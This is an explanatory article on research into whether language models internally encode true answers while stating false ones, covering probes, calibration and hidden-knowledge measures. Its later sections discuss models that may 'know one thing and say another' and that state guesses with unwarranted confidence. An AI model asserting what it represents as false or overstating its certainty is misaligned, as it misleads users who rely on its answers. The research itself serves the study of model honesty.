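# Evidence that language models represent truth internally while asserting falsehoods

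## How a model's answer can be compared with what it represents inside

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question wrongly while their internal numbers indicate the right answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is Sting a police officer?" The model assigns a high probability to "yes", perhaps because Sting is a musician who sang in a band called The Police, but a small classifier applied to the model's internal numbers gives "no". Several research groups have reported this kind of mismatch between what models output and what they appear to encode.

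Wrong answers of this sort are called hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements that a model produces without being instructed to deceive. If a classifier can read the right answer from the model's internal numbers, the obvious explanation, that the model lacks the knowledge, looks incomplete. Some researchers have gone on to say that models "lie". Whether the evidence justifies such a strong word depends a good deal on how the measurements work.

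### From text to hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe a step that amounts to this:

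new vector = old vector + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so the vector at "officer" can come to hold information about "Sting". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time) transforms the vector at each position and often adds facts learned in training. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token question therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, before the model outputs a word.

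After its last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probabilities are for what comes next in the text, so a token can be probable even if it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that when LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model, continues the sentence "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France.

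### Querying and probing

The direct way to find out what a model takes to be true is to query it, which means asking it a question and reading its answer or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, researchers usually take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and rescale them to add up to one. If "yes" gets 0.30, "no" gets 0.10 and the rest goes to words that don't answer the question, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75. This figure can change with the wording of the prompt, so one wrong answer does not establish how the model would respond if the same question were worded differently.

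Probing bypasses the answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what the intermediate layers of a network do. Its usual form is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

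The hidden state is h, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

To train such a probe, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark wrote theirs from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in correctly about half the time. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the hidden state at the full stop, at one fixed layer. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, without changing the language model. Marks and Tegmark also computed w without fitting, by subtracting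 the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. With either method, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and it is a candidate for a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

A probe should be judged by its score on statements it was not trained on. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can almost always sort as many as 4,097 hidden states perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that the probe has learned anything general. The held-out statements should also not be near-copies of the training ones, or memorisation will be mistaken for generalisation.

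Querying and probing are mathematically similar. The model's score for "yes" is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so the rescaled query probability, like the probe's output, is a sigmoid of w·h (leaving aside a normalising step), with w equal to the stored vector for "yes" minus the stored vector for "no". The two methods need not agree, because training fixed the query's direction to predict text, while researchers selected the probe's direction to separate true from false, often in an earlier hidden state. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probing work has repeatedly found information in hidden states that goes beyond what the next-token predictions contain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe also has an advantage, because it learns from many labelled examples and the query typically gets none.

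### Two ways of scoring: AUROC and calibration

Most experiments in this field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

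Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

A detector can have a high AUROC and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing all five scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order is the same, but the scores now average under 6% on a set where 60% of the statements are true. A detector that gives every statement 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its AUROC is 0.5. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when falsehoods are rare. If one statement in a hundred is false, a detector that catches 90% of falsehoods and wrongly flags 10% of truths will be wrong in about eleven of every twelve alarms.

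### What a successful probe shows

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the experimental setup. Researchers train the probe after the model, on a separate task, and the probe's success does not depend on the model's own predictions.

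In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong intermediate result in some of them. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups. At the last token, the AUROC was 0.5 before the first layer, so the signal came from the models' own computation. Yet the same probe was close to chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer. This does not prove that the models ignored the signal, because if it was equally strong in every corrupted problem, it could not have predicted which ones the models would get wrong, even if they used it.

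One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first, which shows how much of the first probe's success comes from memorising. Linear probes tend to pass this check and more complex ones tend to do worse, which is a reason to prefer linear ones. Belinkov adds that the check suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. This is a drawback here because truth is a property of sentences.

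To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. They can subtract the component of h along w, leaving h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, or add a multiple of some vector while the model generates text, which is called steering. They can also transplant hidden states from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced individual hidden states with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some replacements moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE", including those at the end of the statement and at its full stop, so they placed their probes there.

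Such tests do not always show that a model uses the information a probe detects. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, editing hidden states using a probe improved a model's subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed grammatical properties that probes decoded well, and the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse. The model may still have been using those properties, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, a model may hold the same information in several places and fall back on another copy.

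A linear probe's failure to find information is no more conclusive than its success, because the information may be represented nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, because a speaker can honestly say something false. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. If a model believed that Sting was a police officer, it would be honest but wrong to say so, and dishonest to deny it, even though the denial would happen to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) warns that developers often mistake tests of truthfulness for tests of honesty, although these tests mostly measure whether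 a model's beliefs are accurate.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the honest answer as the one that is most probable given the speaker's own beliefs. A speaker can always be honest in this sense, because honesty requires only a best guess, whereas truthfulness may require knowledge the speaker does not have. However, a model that assigns 51% probability to "yes" and answers with an unqualified "yes" also meets this definition. In a discussion of hallucination, honesty must also require that the speaker not convey more confidence than it has. Evans and colleagues include a similar condition, being well calibrated and open about the limits of one's knowledge, in what they call broad truthfulness.

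A lie, for present purposes, is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Other definitions are in circulation. The usual one for humans, Evans and colleagues note, adds that the falsehood is intentional. For AI they drop belief as well as intention and count as "lies" those false statements that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth, since it was unclear to them what beliefs a system like GPT-3 could have. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, keep belief and drop intention. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

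- the text in front of the model clearly states the fact;
- the model gives the other answer once a pressure or incentive to say something else is gone;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

All of this evidence comes from outside the probe, so researchers can use it to test a probe. A probe reading alone is a weaker reason to ascribe a belief to a model. Evans and colleagues expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. A direction that a probe can decode but the model never uses would fail the second requirement.

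### Three readings of the gap

One possible explanation for a case like Sting's is that the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. The probe would then be detecting what the model represents as true, while some later influence, such as a common phrase or a tendency to agree with the user, changes the output.

The model may also be guessing. In that case, its hidden states reflect how weak the grounds for any answer are, but it states the guess as confidently as everything else it writes.

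The probe may instead have learned to detect a feature that correlated with truth in its training examples, such as how familiar a pairing of names is or whether the model is recalling a stored fact.

These accounts predict different results. If the model knows the answer, the probe should be both correct and confident on the questions the model gets wrong, and the model should often answer them correctly under another prompt. If the model is guessing, a well-calibrated probe should give probabilities near one half on those questions. If the probe tracks familiarity, it should fail on statements where familiarity and truth conflict, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", and on topics far from its training examples. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives some reason to expect this last kind of failure. It reports that the internal signal of truthfulness depends mainly on the link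 between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the model's own output when it does not. A probe fitted to one situation may therefore give wrong results in the other.

Steering along a supposed truth direction should change the model's answers if the model relies on that direction, and may do little if the probe found a direction that correlates with truth but that the model doesn't use. If a model is lying when it hallucinates, its hidden states during hallucination should resemble those when it follows an instruction to lie.

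## The view that the model knows the truth and says something else

On this view, a model's hidden states often contain the right answer even when its output is false. In an early argument for this view, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model needs some internal notion of truth just to predict text well. After the false sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", a writer is more likely to move on to other planets. To predict both continuations well, a model has to distinguish the two sentences, so its hidden states should differ in a way that a classifier can detect.

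To test this, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables. A true statement paired an item with a property from its own row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one paired it with a property from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific statements and their opposites, and two people checked them.

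Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. Its input was the language model's hidden state at the last word of a statement, taken from one of five layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not do well on cities by memorising facts about cities. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%. The Llama 2 results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When they queried OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it got only about 54% right.

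They also trained the classifier on shuffled labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% with real labels. The classifier had therefore found a real pattern, but this check cannot show that the pattern was truth. Later researchers found that probes of this kind could fail on negated sentences.

The word "lying" in the title suggests statements that a model makes itself, but OPT-6.7b wrote only 245 of the test sentences. The best layer gave an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76 on those sentences. The classifier tended to accept anything plausible, and labelled about 70% of them true, while human judges labelled 49% true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to raise the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The evidence that a model represents its own false statements as false was therefore much weaker than the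 83% suggests.

### A stronger signal at the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied errors that models made themselves. They had two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. Earlier researchers had mostly probed the end of the question or the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the words that make the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".

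On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the probe's AUROC for the instruction-tuned Mistral model was 0.71 at the last word of the answer and 0.85 at the exact answer. The best score based on output probabilities in the main comparison was 0.75. The probe's lead was larger on arithmetic word problems (0.92 against 0.71) and smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama model on TriviaQA (0.83 against 0.79).

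A probe could get such results by detecting which questions are hard. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose among them. One question was "Which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000?" The Mistral model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked "Blaenavon", the correct answer.

The probe's choices were right on 71% of all the TriviaQA questions. The model's standard answer, made by taking the most probable token at each step, was right on 63%, and a majority vote over the 30 samples was right on 67%. The largest gains came where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples but gave the right one at least once. In these cases, the standard answer was right 11% of the time and the probe's choice was right 53% of the time. A random pick from the samples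 was right 15% of the time, and is perhaps the fairest comparison because these cases were selected for having a wrong majority.

A probe that only favoured rare answers would also do well on those questions, but it would do badly on questions the model usually answers correctly. On these, the actual probe scored 89%, compared with 83% for random picks and 99% for a majority vote, so it sometimes rejected a correct answer that the model gave most of the time. Choosing by probe did not help every model, and it barely changed accuracy on TriviaQA for the version of Mistral without instruction tuning (62% against 63%).

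Orgad and colleagues conclude that models "may encode the correct answer, yet consistently generate an incorrect one". But they do not think that models encode truth in a single way. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on another, but output probabilities alone achieved most of that improvement over chance. The rest came mainly from transfer between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another.

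In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers for each of several tasks. In two of the three small models they compared, the directions of these differences for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.15 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). A probe that detects errors well in one field may therefore be useless in another, so it is hard to say that a model has a single internal record of what it takes to be true.

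### A definition of hidden knowledge

A model that answers wrongly may have given the right answer almost as high a probability. To claim that knowledge is hidden, researchers therefore have to show that the hidden states identify the right answer better than the output probabilities do, and not only better than the model's stated answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition that puts hidden states and output probabilities on the same scale.

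They define knowledge relative to a score, which can be any function that uses the model to rate a proposed answer to a question. Take a question with a set of correct answers (including different wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City") and a set of plausible wrong ones. Pair each correct answer with each wrong one. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition of K also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording per fact. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

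K is much like an AUROC computed separately for each question. Comparing answers within a question matters because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a probe could succeed at classifying separate statements by using a representation of uncertainty. A probe that detects only that a question is hard will lower its score for every answer to that question, which leaves the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged.

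A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, the model gave its standard answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and another model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked them against a reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of these marks by hand and estimated Qwen's accuracy at over 99%. In 64% of cases, the reference answer was not among the samples,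 so they added it to the candidates.

They used three external scores:

- the probability that the model writes the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens;
- the same figure adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage;
- P(True), the probability the model gives to a proposed answer being correct when asked.

The internal score, which came from a linear probe, gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms, so a K of 0.5 for the best external score would correspond to 0.7 for the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them, even when measured without access to hidden states.

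### A worked example

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
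| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "Volvo" just behind "BMW Group" and lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

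Gekhman and colleagues describe a K* of 1 as perfect knowledge, which seems generous here. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, slightly less than an even chance. It gives "Volvo", which is also correct, 0.08, only just above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". If the hidden states encoded a definite belief that Volvo makes the bus, we would expect much higher scores for both correct answers. Low scores don't reduce K, because it depends only on their order. The word "Volvo" also appears in the question, so a mild preference for answers that repeat words from the question would have produced the same ranking.

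### Answers that the models never wrote

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An answer that never appears in 1,000 independent samples very probably has a probability below 0.3%, so the model will almost never produce it. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though it appeared in none of the samples.

Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter count, 7.2% of the questions. A question counts only if none of the samples contained a correct answer in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

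They then measured how often the top-ranked answer was right. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer wherever it was missing, the probe's top-ranked answer was right 32.0% of the time. So 8.3 of the total gain of 10.8 percentage points depended on the added answers.

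### Does the probe read knowledge or add it?

Some of the knowledge might come from the labelled answers used to train the probe, though probably not knowledge of individual facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, none of which was in the test set, and half as many gave almost the same result. They also removed less obvious overlaps, such as a training question that reveals Ann is married to Bob when a test question asks "Who is Bob married to?" Armstrong and colleagues used only 50 labelled questions about other matters, which can hardly have contained the answers. They computed each direction as a simple average over those questions, and choosing answers by that direction beat choosing the most probable one by up to 32 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

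However, even if the labels supply no facts, they might teach a probe to prefer answers with a form common among right ones. This is a particular worry for the inserted answers, which came from a database, while the model generated every competing wrong answer. The correct answers in the training data also matched the database's wording exactly, because Gekhman and colleagues kept only questions where the model's standard answer did so. A probe that had learned to favour the database's wording of names would give the inserted answers an advantage.

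Gekhman and colleagues did take precautions. They gave the model every candidate answer in the same format, as if it had just written that answer in reply to the question. They trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one it had also produced, so that the probe would learn to separate answers to the same question. One likely bias in the probe is a preference for probable answers, because the right answer in each training pair was the model's standard one and the wrong answer came from sampling that favours unusual tokens. That bias would work against the inserted answers, since a probe that had learned only this preference would have ranked them near the bottom.

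This evidence doesn't show how the probe treats foreign answers in general. A direct test would insert wrong answers from the same database, such as someone else's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks them first. Gekhman and colleagues describe no such test, so some of the 9% may be answers that the probe favoured for their form. K* is also fragile, as they acknowledge, because a single mislabelled candidate can change it from 0 to 1. The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but they could compare it with only three, and a better one might close part of the gap.

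In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Across full test sets, probes trained on a different model's hidden states mostly predicted this just as well, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (they agreed on about 80% of the factual ones). On the questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The same pattern held when they added a model with 32 billion parameters. The results suggest that hidden states hold some information about what a particular model can recall, but that a large part of a probe's success at predicting errors may come from detecting questions that are hard for any model. K avoids this problem by comparing answers to a single question.

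### Critiques and larger models

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is not hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, while a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

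The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.89, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model knows better than it answers. The model always scored "yes" above "no", by a wider margin for valid conclusions, so its answer never changed. When Villuri and colleagues shifted the cut-off by a constant, accuracy rose from 50% to 81% without any use of hidden states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The probe's advantage over the yes-no gap was 0.076 in the smallest model and only 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. Some advantage remained in the larger models. On the 82 questions that Qwen3-4B got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

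This is a serious objection to any study that compares a probe with a model's plain yes-or-no answers. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, because moving a cut-off does not change the order of the scores and so does not change K. Their probe also beat P(True), which is essentially the same kind of measure as the yes-no gap. The tasks also differ, since a logic problem gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, while a question about a record label requires recall, and more information may be lost between storage and output.

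In another experiment, closer to the work of Orgad and colleagues, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under strict marking, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. The finding does not undo the TriviaQA results, because "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" do not differ in that way, but probing studies should probably compare their probes with visible features as standard practice.

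Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 9 billion parameters because of the cost. *LUMOS* (2026) tests models with up to 32 billion and separates facts in a model's training data from other facts. For facts in the training data, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters ranked better on probing than on answering. They showed no such gap for the other facts, which is consistent with their having stored facts they failed to express. The gap was smaller at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and at 32 billion it reversed. These comparisons use ranks, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. Together with the shrinking advantage that Villuri and colleagues found, these results give some reason to doubt that gaps like Gemma's 57% persist in much larger models.

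Outside researchers generally cannot run the test on the leading commercial models, because the companies do not release the hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses prompts instead. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original context, and as known only if the model also answers questions about it reliably when the wording changes. By this measure, the main limit is recall. That is consistent with the idea that models store more than they can produce on request, but the method compares two kinds of output and does not show what the hidden states contain when the model gives a wrong answer.

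### Failing to produce an answer and withholding it

If a model stores the right answer and gives a wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that it is holding something back. The researchers' own explanations are more mundane. Azaria and Mitchell list three:

- A model cannot take back a token once it has written it. Having written that Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, is in "the republic of", it cannot finish the sentence correctly, since Morocco is a kingdom, and it writes "Niger".
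- There may be many ways to put the truth and only one common way to put the falsehood, so that the falsehood is the most probable single continuation.
- Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that processes favouring probable text may override those favouring true text, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. None of these accounts involves the model avoiding an answer because it is true.

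Gekhman and colleagues computed the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" after feeding those words to the model, so the hidden state comes from a model reading the answer. There is no evidence that the answer was available when the model was about to write "BMW". A person who cannot name the maker of a bus, guesses wrongly, and then picks the right company from a list has not lied, because they recognized an answer they could not recall. The signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the exact answer has the same limitation, because by the time the model computes a hidden state at "Caerleon", it has already written at least part of the word. Before the answer begins, their probe could predict fairly well whether the model would be right (an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral on TriviaQA), but a hidden state can predict this without containing the right answer.

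Multiple-choice questions are a better test in this respect, since the model reads all the options before it answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One predicted the correct option and was right more often than the model. The other predicted the option the model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy. The hidden states thus carried information about both the correct answer and the different one the model gave. Of these results, this is perhaps the closest to a model that knows one thing and says another. However, the model may have failed to use the information rather than suppressed it, and a probe cannot distinguish the two without an intervention such as steering.

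The case for a failure of honesty is stronger for what a model writes after its mistake. Once it has written "Caerleon", the hidden states at that word carry some indication that it is wrong, and the model could still correct itself or express doubt. If it continues confidently instead, it conveys more certainty than its hidden states appear to support, whether or not it could have given the right answer.

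## The view that the model registers uncertainty and guesses

On this view, when a model hallucinates, its probabilities or hidden states indicate that its answer may be wrong, but the model does not hold the right one. It answers anyway because its training has taught it to.

The main early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

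### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues first gave the models questions with lettered options and compared the probability of each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests; MMLU, a set of exam questions; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved it further.

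Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an answer in full instead of giving its letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. A model can pick the best of several concrete options just by comparing them, but to pick "none of the above" it has to judge that all the others are wrong, which is closer to what it must do before saying "I don't know".

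### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could judge answers one at a time. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. On a mix of right and wrong options from BIG-Bench, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Gekhman and colleagues later compared P(True) with their own probe.

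Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly with short answers and less with long ones such as computer programs. For instance, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third president would first see a list on which Thomas Jefferson appeared twice.

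Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This makes sense if a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible. It also limits how far self-checking can go, because the mistakes a model is most likely to make are among the hardest for it to catch.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) needs a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They had each model answer every training question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of 20/30. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict these targets.

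The target is a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could succeed about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

Training on TriviaQA gave good results on new trivia questions and mixed results elsewhere. The table shows the largest model's scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

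| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model separated easy from hard arithmetic very well, but on story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. Training on the first four tasks fixed most of this. On the word problems, which were in neither training set, the broader training changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. P(IK) therefore ranked questions on new tasks better than chance, but its values were often wrong.

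P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though no training question had come with an article. On word problems, correct hints raised P(IK), hints belonging to other problems lowered it, and incorrect hints partly misled the model.

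A P(IK) score could still just measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only the other did. The corresponding averages for the second model were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model thus had some information about its own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points. This small difference fits the later finding of Ashuach and colleagues that much of what predicts a model's errors is common to different models.

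### How post-training changed calibration

Most of these results concern base models, but the public uses models that have gone through post-training. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature, which here meant dividing the models' token scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, largely restored calibration on three tests.

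Suppose a model has only two options and scores "A" 5 points above "B". The probability of "A" is then 99.3%. Dividing the scores by 2.5 narrows the gap to 2 points and lowers the probability to 88%, without changing the order of the options. Post-training had therefore inflated these models' confidence without destroying the information about which answers were more likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that this kind of adjustment could not repair.

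OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of this result.

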